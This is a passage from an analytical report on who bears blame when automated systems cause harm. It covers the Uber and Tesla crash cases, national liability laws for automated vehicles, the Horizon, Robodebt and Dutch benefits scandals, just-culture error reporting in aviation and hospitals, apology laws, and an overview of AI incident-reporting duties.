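The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her personal phone. It also criticized Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers badly and doing too little to counter people's tendency to stop paying attention when automation seems to be working. The board cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. Its chairman put more weight on the company's role than the formal finding did. In Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019), he calls the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organization that had not made safety its top priority.

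The criminal case, by contrast, held only Vasquez responsible. Prosecutors in Maricopa County, where the crash happened, had worked with Uber before, so they asked the Yavapai County Attorney to decide on charges. Polk (2019), who held that office, replied in a letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, but gave no reasons (Jones Day, 2019). The case then returned to Maricopa County, which charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), Vasquez admitted the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' probation. The defence argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put Vasquez in the car without a second employee. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, so no civil jury decided how to divide the fault.

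Elish's idea fits this case only partly. Vasquez, the nearest human, was the only one to face charges, but she also had a real chance to prevent the death. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in that seat to respond instantly. That is a good question about a driver who gets a sudden alarm, but a weaker one about a driver who, according to the NTSB, was distracted throughout the trip. The better argument for Vasquez is that Uber gave one person a job that people are known to do badly and then didn't check how well she did it.

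A civil jury in Florida divided the fault for a fatal crash between the driver and Tesla. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo using Autopilot, which helps with steering and speed but requires the driver to stay alert. McGee dropped a phone and bent down to find it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

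The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have disabled Autopilot on that kind of road, used a camera to check that drivers were watching, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) replied that McGee had a foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

In August 2025, the jury put 33% of the responsibility on Tesla and 67% on McGee. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million. Tesla owes only its share of that, about $43 million, but the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla therefore owes about $243 million in total, almost twice the victims' losses. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial.

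The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026), and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, so the verdict could still change.

| If the appeals court... | Tesla would owe about |
|---|---|
| upholds the whole verdict | $243 million |
| caps punitive damages at three times Tesla's share of the losses | $170 million |
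| caps them at the same amount as that share | $85 million |
| removes punitive damages | $43 million |
| finds that Tesla was not liable | nothing |

The court could also order a new trial. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment, or at least apply the three-times cap. In its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues on behalf of business groups that the verdict punishes Tesla for adding one safety feature without adding others, which would discourage companies from adding any. That worry is reasonable in general, but it is less convincing if a feature makes drivers feel safe enough to look away, because the feature then creates some of the risk that the missing ones would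 have reduced.

McGee fits the idea of a moral crumple zone even less than Vasquez does, because he was steering and accelerating, and admitted that he wouldn't have crashed if he had paid attention. The jury still put a third of the fault on the manufacturer, so a careless driver doesn't always absorb all the blame. But in 2023, two California juries cleared Tesla in cases where the plaintiffs blamed Autopilot for crashes.

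Uber and Tesla faced different legal questions. Prosecutors considered whether Uber had committed a crime and did not charge it, while the Florida jury considered who should pay and found Tesla liable. In both cases the driver was judged the main cause, and the company ended up owing or paying money.

### Drivers in Japan and China, and a car without one

Courts in Japan and China have also put responsibility on the driver when the car was only assisting with the driving. In 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot ran into a group of people who had stopped on Japan's Tomei Expressway after an earlier accident, killing one of them. The driver had dozed off. In 2020, the Yokohama District Court gave the driver a three-year sentence, suspended for five years. The victim's family sued Tesla in California, but a federal judge dismissed the case, ruling that it belonged in a Japanese court.

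China's Supreme People's Court published a similar decision in 2026 as a guiding case, which lower courts are expected to follow. A drunk man had turned on his car's driver assistance, used a device to get around its monitoring system and moved to the passenger seat. The court treated him as the driver and agreed that he was guilty of dangerous driving. The case doesn't show how Chinese courts would treat a manufacturer after a death, because the court considered only what the man had done.

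When a car has no driver, people have to blame someone else for a crash. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath it, dragging her about six metres. There was no employee in the taxi who could be blamed instead of the company. California suspended Cruise's permits, and its chief executive resigned within seven weeks of the accident. Much of the anger was about what Cruise had told regulators afterwards, so the accident alone might not have led to the resignation.

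### Laws that decide in advance

Several countries have passed laws so that courts don't have to work out responsibility from scratch after each crash. These laws depend on how much of the driving the car does, which engineers divide into levels. A Level 2 car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions and can ask the human to take over. A Level 4 car needs no human driver within a defined area or set of conditions, and a Level 5 car would need none anywhere.

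Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes furthest in protecting the person in the driving seat. A company must get authorization for a self-driving car and then answers to regulators for how the car drives. Prosecutors can't charge the person in the seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", with offences such as careless driving for what the car does while driving itself. This protection ends if the car signals the person to take over and the time allowed for this runs out. The person remains responsible for matters such as insurance. A company that gives regulators false safety information commits a crime, and its senior managers can be guilty too.

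*Liability for Autonomous Vehicle Torts* (2025) explains that, under a 2018 law, the insurer pays the victim of a crash caused by an automated car driving itself, whoever was at fault. The insurer can then recover the money from the liable party.

The 2024 Act would not have helped Vasquez or McGee, although it seems to address the moral crumple zone directly. Vasquez was testing a car that nobody had authorized as safe to drive itself, and McGee's car was designed to assist a driver. The Act protects people only once a car has met its safety standard, so they can still be held responsible when the technology is least reliable. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

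German law holds the keeper of a car, usually its owner, strictly liable for deaths and injuries the car causes, and compulsory insurance covers the cost. Roussou, Kontaxi and colleagues, in *Comparative Analysis of Liability Frameworks for Automated Vehicles*, explain that Germany kept strict liability for owners when it allowed automated driving in 2017, raised the limits on what they can owe, and required cars to record whether the human or the system was in control. Even when the system is driving, the victim can still claim from the keeper and the keeper's insurer, who may then pursue the manufacturer over a defect. *Liability for Autonomous Vehicle Torts* describes the arrangement less accurately, saying that liability passes to the manufacturer when the system is driving.

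Since 2021, Germany has also allowed Level 4 cars in approved areas if a remote "technical supervisor" is available to oversee them. The supervisor can switch a car off or approve a manoeuvre when the car can't proceed on its own. Unlike Vasquez, the supervisor doesn't have to watch the road constantly, and the car's keeper must insure the supervisor against claims. But the supervisor sees only what the car transmits and may have little time to judge it. If someone dies after the supervisor approves a bad manoeuvre, prosecutors can investigate the supervisor for negligence, but they can't charge the company with homicide. This puts the supervisor in a similar position to the employee who clicked "approve" in the flood case.

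Japan has allowed driverless services since April 2023. A company needs a permit and has to appoint someone to monitor its vehicles, either remotely or on board, and respond to accidents. Whoever operates a vehicle for their own benefit must compensate people it injures unless they can prove that they took care, that the victim or a third party was at fault, and that the vehicle had no defect. Proving all three is hard, so the rule works almost like strict liability. A government panel decided in 2018 to keep this rule for cars up to Level 4. Criminal responsibility is harder to settle because prosecutors would have to find an individual, such as an engineer, manager or supervisor, whose own carelessness caused a death, as they had to after the JR West derailment.

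China still had no national law on liability for automated cars at the end of 2025. Its general traffic law requires the driver's side to pay up to 10% of a pedestrian's loss even when it did nothing wrong, and more if it was at fault. Cities have added their own rules. In Shenzhen, a driver who is present pays if the car is at fault. If a fully automated car has no driver, the owner or manager pays and can then claim from the manufacturer over a defect. Roussou and colleagues apply the driver rule to Level 4 cars, while *Liability for Autonomous Vehicle Torts* applies the owner-or-manager rule. The two papers also disagree about Beijing. One says that responsibility depends on whether the automated system was switched on, and the other says that the city leaves the matter to higher law.

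Hangzhou names the on-board safety officer as a possible responsible party, and Suzhou includes passengers. These rules are a little closer to the results of the crash experiments in China and South Korea, in which participants held the occupants of driverless cars partly responsible for accidents they couldn't have prevented. But one city's list isn't evidence that its lawmakers were following public opinion, and other Chinese cities chose differently.

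Despite these differences, all four countries let the victim claim from someone with insurance, and usually leave any claim against the manufacturer until later. Psychologists class some of these countries as individualist and others as collectivist, yet they have arrived at much the same solution, probably because insurers can pay quickly and victims can't easily investigate software.

### Horizon

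In 1999, Britain's state-owned Post Office began to introduce Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu. Software errors made it look as though money was missing from branches. The subpostmasters who ran the branches were contractually liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, and the Post Office treated unexplained shortfalls as their fault. Many used their savings to cover the shortfalls. Courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of crimes such as theft and false accounting, and the Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them.

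No subpostmaster could inspect Horizon's code. Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. This is the closest match for a moral crumple zone of all the cases here, because the people nearest to the machine took the blame for errors they could neither see nor correct.

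A group of 555 subpostmasters proved in the High Court in 2019 that Horizon's errors could have caused the shortfalls. They settled for £57.75 million, most of which went on the cost of bringing the case. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament cancelled hundreds more in 2024. A public inquiry found, in the first part of its report in 2025, that Post Office employees had known, or should have known, that the system could make errors, while the organization maintained that its data was always accurate.

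By mid-2025, the government had paid more than £1 billion in compensation. Fujitsu had accepted a moral obligation to contribute but hadn't yet paid anything. No minister resigned. Paula Vennells, who led the Post Office from 2012 to 2019, gave up a national honour in 2024 after a television drama revived public anger.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme failed because of a simple calculation. Welfare payments depended on a person's fortnightly earnings, but the tax office held annual figures. From 2015, the government divided each person's annual income evenly across the year's fortnights and used the result to look for overpayments.

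Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The calculation therefore showed A$1,000 of income in each fortnight when they had earned nothing, and produced a false debt.

People who received these demands had to disprove them, sometimes with years-old payslips. In late 2016, the minister in charge warned people with welfare debts that "you may end up in prison". The scheme wrongly claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. In 2019, the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful.

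The Australian government cancelled the Robodebt debts, returned about A$750 million and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation. In 2025, it agreed to pay another A$475 million. A royal commission, the most powerful kind of Australian public inquiry, reported in 2023 that ministers and senior officials had ignored or hidden doubts about whether the scheme was legal. It found that Scott Morrison, who had been the social services minister and later became prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled, which Morrison denied. Kathryn Campbell, who had led the department that ran the scheme, resigned from another government post soon after the report. No minister resigned from office over Robodebt, and the party responsible had lost power by the time of the report.

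### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. From 2013, it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and for several years one of the factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official reviewed the highest-scoring applications but didn't learn why they had scored so high.

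The model was only part of the problem. Investigators also targeted whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency. The authority interpreted the law so strictly that a parent who hadn't paid a few hundred euros of the childcare costs could have to repay a whole year's benefits. Some parents lost their homes as a result. A better model would have picked out different parents, but they would still have faced the same demands.

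In December 2020, a Dutch parliamentary committee criticized ministers and the tax authority. It also criticized parliament for passing a harsh law and the courts for upholding it. The state promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognized as a victim. Menno Snel, the junior finance minister, had already resigned in 2019. Prime Minister Mark Rutte and his entire cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021.

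### Who took the blame, and when

| | Blamed first | Blamed after inquiries | Who paid compensation | Who resigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Subpostmasters | The Post Office, its staff and Fujitsu | Mostly taxpayers | No minister |
| Robodebt | Benefit recipients | Ministers and senior officials | Taxpayers | One senior official |
| Dutch benefits | Parents | Ministers, tax officials, parliament and courts | Taxpayers | A junior minister, then the cabinet |

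Elish's idea describes the first column better than the second. In all three countries, officials first blamed individuals with little power, and blamed the institution only after years of lawsuits, journalism and inquiries (about 20 years for Horizon). But Elish was writing about people who operate machines. Australian benefit recipients and Dutch parents weren't operating anything, and the front-line staff who used the systems largely escaped blame. Like the subpostmasters, the recipients and parents had to prove the computer wrong without access to the information they needed. The burden of proof may explain who was blamed first better than closeness to the machine does.

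The Dutch resignations are the clearest evidence here that leaders outside East Asia also answer for their institutions. Some members of the cabinet had nothing to do with childcare benefits, so their departure resembles the proxy blame that Japanese students placed on a new school principal. Rutte is a weaker example of proxy blame because he was prime minister throughout the scandal. The resignation also had limited practical effect, because an election was due two months later, the ministers stayed on as caretakers, and Rutte's party won. He remained prime minister until 2024.

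These few chosen cases can't establish a difference between cultures. Britain, Australia and the Netherlands all score as strongly individualist, yet only the Dutch cabinet resigned. Dutch governments are coalitions, which fall more easily, and the committee reported while the people it criticized were still in power. The car cases also differ in the technology involved and the kind of court that judged them.

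The three government cases are also unusual because the truth came out. If a computer wrongly accuses someone who then pays or pleads guilty, and nobody checks, the records show an ordinary debt or theft. So the cases where the nearest person permanently took all the blame are the hardest to find.

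## Does fear of blame stop people reporting errors, and does this vary by country?

Post Office staff knew, or should have known, about Horizon's errors long before the public did. Organizations often depend on the people who made or noticed an error to report it, and those people may keep quiet if they expect to be blamed. Hospitals and airlines have studied this problem for decades, because most errors there harm nobody but show where the next accident could come from. Fear of blame seems to reduce reporting, though it is often not the main obstacle, and the differences between countries don't fit a simple East-West divide.

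Both industries have tried to reduce this fear with a "just culture", a reporting policy that protects people from punishment for honest mistakes but not for reckless or deliberate misconduct. James Reason, who developed the Swiss cheese model of accidents, recommended asking whether a colleague with the same training would have done the same in that position. In the flood case, an employee who approved the agent's proposal without reading it would probably pass this test if everyone else in the office did the same, but one who clicked through a clear flood warning to get home early probably wouldn't.

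### How protected reporting works

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) makes just culture a legal requirement in civil aviation. A report normally passes through these steps:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, engineer or other front-line worker reports the event, usually to their employer, within 72 hours. They must report events that pose a significant risk and may report others.
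2. The employer removes names before storing the report. It can also separate the staff who handle reports from the rest of the company.
3. The employer looks for the hazard behind the event and sends the national authority its first findings within 30 days if they point to a safety risk.
4. The authority adds the report to a European database. Regulators and investigators can use the database to prevent accidents, but not to attribute blame or liability.

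Employers can't punish staff on the basis of what they report, with two exceptions. Britain kept both when it left the EU, and *Article 16 Protection of the information source* gives the British wording. Protection ends if the person broke the rules deliberately. It also ends if they showed a "severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" and a profound failure of professional responsibility, causing foreseeable damage or seriously compromising safety. National criminal law still applies, so a worker whose employer can't discipline them may still be prosecuted.

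In the United States, pilots and others send safety reports to NASA, which has no power over their licences, instead of to the FAA, which regulates aviation. According to FAA's *AC 00-46E*, NASA returns the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name and deletes other identifying details. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it will waive the fine or suspension under the policy described in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program (ASRP) for UAS*, provided that the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, was the person's first in five years, and was reported to NASA within ten days.

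Accidents therefore fall outside the American protection, and NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. If the property firm had a similar scheme, an employee could safely report that the agent had nearly switched off a flood pump, but not that it had actually switched one off.

### What happened when the rules changed

Denmark provides evidence that people report more errors when they are protected from punishment. Its air traffic controllers filed about 15 incident reports a year until a 2001 law promised them confidentiality and freedom from punishment. In the first year under the law, they filed more than 900. Their mistakes can hardly have increased 60-fold, so nearly all of these events must have gone unreported before. But the law also made it an offence not to report, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from less fear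 and how much from the stricter duty to report.

In the Netherlands, air traffic controllers reportedly filed about half as many reports after prosecutors charged three of them over a 1998 near-collision at Amsterdam's airport. Fear is the most likely explanation, because the duty to report had not changed.

The EU's regulation also led to many more reports, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2020)733* (2020). The accident rate fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights after the regulation came into force, but the Commission concedes it can't separate the effect of reporting from that of other safety improvements. Eleven member states had failed to appoint a body to enforce the just culture rules. In small companies, removing a name from a report does little good because colleagues can often work out who was on duty.

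### What hospital staff say and what they do

Hospitals in dozens of countries have used the same American patient safety questionnaire. Its "non-punitive response to error" score is the average share of staff who reject three statements, including that their mistakes are held against them and that mistakes are kept in their personnel file. *The characteristics of patient safety culture in Japan, Taiwan and the United States* (Fujita, Seto and colleagues, 2013) compared results from surveys between 2006 and 2010.

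| | Japan | Taiwan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff with valid answers | 6,963 | 10,019 | 291,341 |
| Hospitals | 14 | 74 | 884 |
| Non-punitive response to error | 43% | 29% | 42% |
| Staff usually report mistakes that do no harm | 68% | 33% | 61% |
| Filed at least one report in the past year | 64% | 48% | 47% |

Fujita and colleagues found that Japanese and American staff were almost equally worried about punishment. Taiwanese staff were 0.40 standard deviations more worried than Japanese staff and 0.33 more worried than American staff, but both gaps fall below the 0.5 that the researchers set as the smallest difference worth interpreting. They had expected Japan and Taiwan to resemble each other and differ from the United States.

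The last two rows show that staff opinions about reporting are a poor guide to whether staff file reports. Taiwanese staff were about half as likely as American staff to say that their colleagues usually report harmless mistakes, a gap of 0.68 standard deviations, but almost the same share of each group had filed a report themselves. Japanese staff were no less afraid of punishment than Americans but much more likely to have filed a report. Fujita and colleagues suggest that Japanese staff had become familiar with reporting. Japan had required hospitals to run internal reporting systems since 2002.

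Nurses tend to file more reports than other staff, and they made up 58% of the Japanese sample but only 37% of the American one. This probably explains only a small part of the gap between the two countries. To explain all of it, about 98% of nurses and 17% of other staff in both countries would need to have filed a report. It can't explain the gap between Japan and Taiwan at all, because 57% of the Taiwanese sample were nurses. A bigger concern is that the Japanese results come from only 14 hospitals, all of which volunteered.

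European results also suggest that fear is not the only thing that determines whether staff report errors. *Patient safety culture in a university hospital emergency department in Switzerland* found relatively little fear of punishment in that department, but two thirds of the 98 staff who answered had reported nothing in six months. Of the four countries it compared, the United States had the most fear and the highest score for reporting. *Patient safety in surgical environments* found that operating-theatre staff at a Norwegian hospital scored 28 percentage points higher than American hospital staff on non-punitive response, but this is weak evidence about Norway because it compares one department with whole hospitals.

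Hospital staff almost everywhere give low scores for non-punitive response to errors. Scores were below 50% in all six Brazilian maternity hospitals in *Association between patient safety culture, adverse events, and essential practices during childbirth*, and 24% among 596 hospital workers in south-west Ethiopia in *Patient safety culture and associated factors*. *Status of patient safety culture in Arab countries*, a review of surveys from across the region, found that staff rated non-punitive response the least practised part of safety culture. *Patient safety culture assessment in five public hospitals of Sichuan Province* attributes the problem in China partly to hospitals linking errors to performance reviews. Because staff in such different societies share a fear of blame, national culture can't be its main source.

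Many errors go unreported for reasons other than fear of blame. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department compared cases of harm to hospital patients with hospitals' own incident records, and found that staff had reported only 14% of them. Administrators said that staff did not think they needed to report most of the missing events. Removing the fear of punishment would not get those events reported. A high number of reports also does not mean that a hospital is dangerous. When the management scholar Amy Edmondson studied nursing teams in the 1990s, the teams with more open leaders had higher recorded error rates, apparently because their members were more willing to mention mistakes.

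### Power distance in air traffic control

In countries with high power distance, where people expect deference to superiors, junior employees may find it harder to report a problem. In *Safety culture and power*, Tear, Reader and colleagues (2020) tested this with 13,573 air traffic staff from 21 national services. Staff in high-power-distance countries viewed their organization's safety culture less favorably. Managers everywhere viewed it more favorably than front-line staff did, and the gap between managers and controllers was wider in countries with higher power distance. Managers in those countries may therefore be especially slow to learn that their staff don't feel able to speak up.

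In surveys in 17 European countries between 2011 and 2013, staff rated incident reporting in their organization from 1 to 5.

| Average rating of incident reporting | Front-line staff | Managers |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Europe | 4.08 | 4.17 |
| Western Europe | 3.23 | 3.42 |
| Eastern Europe | 3.00 | 3.37 |
| Southern Europe | 2.26 | 3.55 |

Two facts weaken the strong support that the southern figures seem to give the theory. Eastern Europe has the highest average power distance of the four regions but only a modest gap between managers and staff. One country's service also supplied about two thirds of the southern front-line answers, so a dispute at that employer could have lowered the southern average.

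Across all 17 countries, the correlation between national power distance and ratings of incident reporting was −0.28, so power distance accounts for about 8% of the variation between individuals. For collectivism the correlation was −0.19, or about 4%. Uncertainty avoidance, the extent to which people in a country feel uneasy about unfamiliar situations, had a stronger correlation of −0.40, or 16%. Noort, Reader and colleagues (2016) also linked high uncertainty avoidance to a weaker safety culture in *The relationship between national culture and safety culture*, which covered 13,616 participants from 21 European countries. Their team shares several members with Tear's, so the two results probably aren't independent. All of these surveys measured what staff thought of reporting rather than how many reports they made.

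### When prosecutors and investigators want the same facts

On 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets carrying 677 people were on converging paths south-west of Tokyo. A trainee controller, working under an instructor, told the wrong jet to descend. According to *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001*, the jets' collision-avoidance systems then instructed that jet to climb and the other to descend. The first jet's captain followed the controller and the second jet's crew followed the system, so both jets descended towards each other. The instructor tried to step in but called a flight number that didn't exist. The jets missed each other by about 130 feet, and the violent last-second manoeuvre injured 100 people.

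Investigators said the two main causes were the controllers' mix-up and the captain's decision to follow the controllers instead of the system. They also found that no international rule, Japanese regulation or company manual told pilots to obey the system when a controller contradicted it. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, rewrote its rule to tell pilots this after a 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, in which a crew had faced the same conflict and 71 people died.

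Prosecutors charged only the two controllers. A Tokyo court acquitted them because it thought they could not have foreseen the accident and saw no causal link between it and the mistaken flight numbers, according to The Japan Times' *Controllers acquitted in 01 near miss* (2006). The High Court reversed this in 2008, and the Supreme Court upheld the convictions by four votes to one in 2010. Even the majority said the controllers were not solely responsible, as The Japan Times' *Making the skies safe for air travel* (2010) notes. The instructor received a suspended sentence of 18 months, and the trainee received one of 12 months. Both lost their jobs, although the regulator had thought a 10% pay cut and a reprimand were enough.

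The case became a standard example of what just culture is supposed to prevent. Pilots' and controllers' federations and the Flight Safety Foundation objected that nobody had meant any harm and warned of "a climate of fear" around safety investigations, according to ATC Network's *Front line operators and Flight Safety Foundation criticize the conviction*. Investigators need controllers to explain frankly what they saw, assumed and overlooked, but a prosecutor can use the same account to prove negligence. FlightGlobal reported that the controllers' federation also objected to the use of evidence from a safety investigation in a criminal trial. It is not certain that such evidence was used, because Suzuki, in *日本航空機ニアミス事故と刑事司法*, a legal study of the case, could not establish how the courts had treated the accident report.

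The same conflict arose again after a Japan Airlines jet hit a coast guard plane at Tokyo's Haneda airport on 2 January 2024, killing five of the six people on the smaller plane. Police and safety investigators opened parallel inquiries, according to Cyprus Mail's *Police probe possible negligence in Tokyo runway collision* (2024). ALPA Japan (2024), a pilots' association, asked for the two inquiries to be kept completely separate. In Japan Press Weekly's *Unlike Japan, international standards for air accident investigations focuses on prevention* (2024), a federation of aviation unions says police are likely to see what witnesses tell the safety board, because the two bodies have agreed to cooperate. Japan has formally notified ICAO that its practice differs from the international standard.

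Japan has looked for causes beyond individual error despite the threat of prosecution. The safety board's interim report described three misunderstandings that combined to cause the Haneda collision. In ICAO's *Updates of Measures to Prevent Runway Incursions* (2026), Japan reports that it has since improved runway alerts, made teamwork training compulsory for pilots and assigned 56 controllers to a new coordinating role. The investigation was still open in September 2026.

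Critics of the 2010 convictions predicted that controllers would stop talking but offered no figures comparing reports before and after. Japanese hospital staff were filing many reports in 2009, a few months after an obstetrician was acquitted in a widely publicized trial over a patient's death. Prosecutions may do little to discourage reports of small errors but still make witnesses much less frank after a disaster, which a survey of routine reporting would not detect.

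### Compensation without proof of fault

Some countries have largely removed doctors' fear of being sued, which is a separate problem from fear of prison or dismissal. New Zealand has had a state scheme for accidental injuries since 1974, and since 2005 it has covered injuries caused by medical treatment whether or not anyone was at fault. In return, patients generally can't sue for compensation. Sweden's patient insurance dates from 1975 and pays for injuries that an experienced specialist could have avoided, whether or not the doctor was careless. Swedish patients can still sue but seldom do. Both countries handle complaints against professionals separately from compensation.

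If lawsuits keep doctors silent, patients in these countries should hear about errors more often. David Studdert and Troyen Brennan reported in 2001 that Swedish doctors took an active part in 60% to 80% of claims, for example by telling patients that they might be eligible and helping with the form. An American doctor would have little reason to help a patient prepare a lawsuit. In New Zealand, however, Marie Bismark and colleagues found in 2006 that only about 3% of hospital patients with an injury that qualified for compensation had claimed it. In a New York study from the 1980s, fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence made a claim. The two studies counted different kinds of injury, but New Zealand's rate was only slightly higher even though its patients did not need to sue.

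Doctors' attitudes to disclosing errors don't depend much on the threat of lawsuits either. Thomas Gallagher and colleagues surveyed 2,637 doctors in the United States and Canada in a study published in 2006. Lawsuits are less common in Canada, but attitudes in the two countries were similar, with Canadians slightly more in favour of disclosure. Overall, 98% said doctors should tell patients about serious errors, and 58% had done so at least once. Doctors who thought a lawsuit more likely were no less supportive of disclosure. Embarrassment and a professional culture that expects doctors not to make mistakes could explain much of why doctors stay silent, and no compensation scheme can remove those.

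Hospitals can also be open about errors while patients keep the right to sue. In 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals began admitting errors and offering compensation before patients sued. New claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits. Claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan too, so the programme may not explain the whole drop, but admitting errors didn't bring the surge in lawsuits that hospital lawyers tend to fear.

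### What an apology admits

A doctor or company that explains an error will usually want to apologize too, but people disagree about whether an apology accepts blame. In *Cultural Differences in the Function and Meaning of Apologies* (2011), William Maddux and colleagues asked American and Japanese students how often they had apologized in the past week. The Americans averaged about 4.5 apologies and the Japanese about 11. The Americans were more likely to think that apologizing means accepting blame, while the Japanese were more likely to apologize for things they had not done.

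The difference in frequency is partly linguistic, because the everyday Japanese word *sumimasen* can mean "sorry", "excuse me" or "thank you". A second experiment, which avoided this problem, had Japanese and American students watch a job applicant apologize for deliberately filing a false tax return for a client. The Japanese students were more willing than the Americans to trust the applicant afterwards. The Americans seem to have taken the apology as confirmation that the applicant was dishonest. If this holds outside universities, Americans may hear a confession when a Japanese executive apologizes for an accident, even though the executive may mean only that the company regrets it.

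But East Asian countries differ on whether courts can order an apology. China's Civil Code lists an apology among the remedies a court can order, alongside damages. Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 1956 that judges could order a defendant to publish an apology in a newspaper. South Korea's Constitutional Court ruled in 1991 that such orders violate freedom of conscience, because they force people to express remorse they may not feel.

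Countries where an apology can be taken as an admission of fault have passed laws to reduce the legal risk of apologizing. Massachusetts passed the first American apology law in 1986, and most states now have one. Most of these laws protect only expressions of sympathy, so a doctor's "I'm sorry this happened" can't be used as evidence, but "I'm sorry I gave you the wrong dose" can. British Columbia and Hong Kong also protect admissions of fault. In England, an apology does not by itself amount to an admission of negligence.

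Laws that protect only expressions of sympathy may do more harm than good. Jennifer Robbennolt (2003) asked 145 people to imagine that a cyclist had injured them and then offered a settlement. Without an apology, 52% said they would accept, compared with 73% if the cyclist took responsibility and 35% if the cyclist only expressed sympathy. Research on real cases also gives little support to these narrow laws. Benjamin McMichael and colleagues (2019) studied American malpractice claims and found that apology laws did not reduce them, and that doctors who don't perform surgery became more likely to be sued. One possible reason is that an apology alerts patients to an error they would not otherwise have suspected, while the law still lets them prove it by other means.

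### Does protection let the powerful off?

A company could use just culture to hide its own failures. If reports are confidential and nobody can use them to assign liability, victims may never learn that an airline had received twenty warnings about the same fault. Employers also write their own just culture rules, so the managers who decide whether a mistake was honest may have caused it by understaffing.

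Sparing junior staff from blame can even protect their superiors. Lupton and Warren (2016), in *Managing Without Blame*, describe a study of a no-blame policy on the railways. Train drivers readily accepted that an incident was their error because admitting it had no consequences for them, and investigators then had less reason to look for failures higher up. The same could happen at a property firm if employees readily admitted to careless clicks and nobody asked why one click could stop a flood pump.

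Punishing people more readily wouldn't solve this, because punishment often fails to reach the powerful either. In the Japan Airlines case, the courts convicted a trainee and an instructor, but nobody stood trial for the gap in the rules that had left the captain to choose between two contradictory orders.

Lupton and Warren also point out that the case for no-blame policies assumes a particular view of blame. If blame is only a tool for improving behaviour, an organization can drop it whenever it does more harm by discouraging reports than good by improving behaviour. But some philosophers see blame as a response to a damaged relationship, or as a protest against a wrong. On those views, an injured patient who is told that "the system failed" has lost something that better procedures can't replace. This is a good reason to keep public findings of fault against organizations, even where individual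 workers are protected from punishment.

The objection is therefore strongest against schemes that hide the facts along with the reporter's name. A scheme can protect what an employee says while leaving logs, maintenance records and earlier warnings open to courts and regulators. An outside body can also decide whether a mistake was honest, so the employer doesn't judge its own case. In the flood case, the tenant's lawyer would not see the employee's admission that they clicked without reading, but could still obtain the approval log. If the log showed that staff had approved 400 proposals that week at an average of two seconds each, it would be better evidence against the firm than the admission.

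## What must be disclosed after an AI incident, and to whom?

Aviation's reporting systems rely on individual workers to describe their own mistakes. The new AI laws instead require companies to report, usually only after a serious incident, meaning a harm or near-harm grave enough to meet the threshold each law sets. Most of these thresholds are so high that probably nobody would have to report the flood in any of the jurisdictions below.

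| | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, largest general-purpose models | Developer | A serious incident involving the model | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office |
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Developer | Death, or serious harm to health, property, the environment, infrastructure or basic rights | 15 days, less in the gravest cases | National authority or the AI Office |
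| California | Developer | Mass harm, some injuries, or certain kinds of deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York (from January 2027) | Developer | Nearly the same as California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | New office in the financial regulator |
| China | Operator of a network | A cybersecurity incident above a set level | 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Cyberspace authority, and police for critical infrastructure |

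South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom have no comparable duty to report individual AI incidents.

### The European Union

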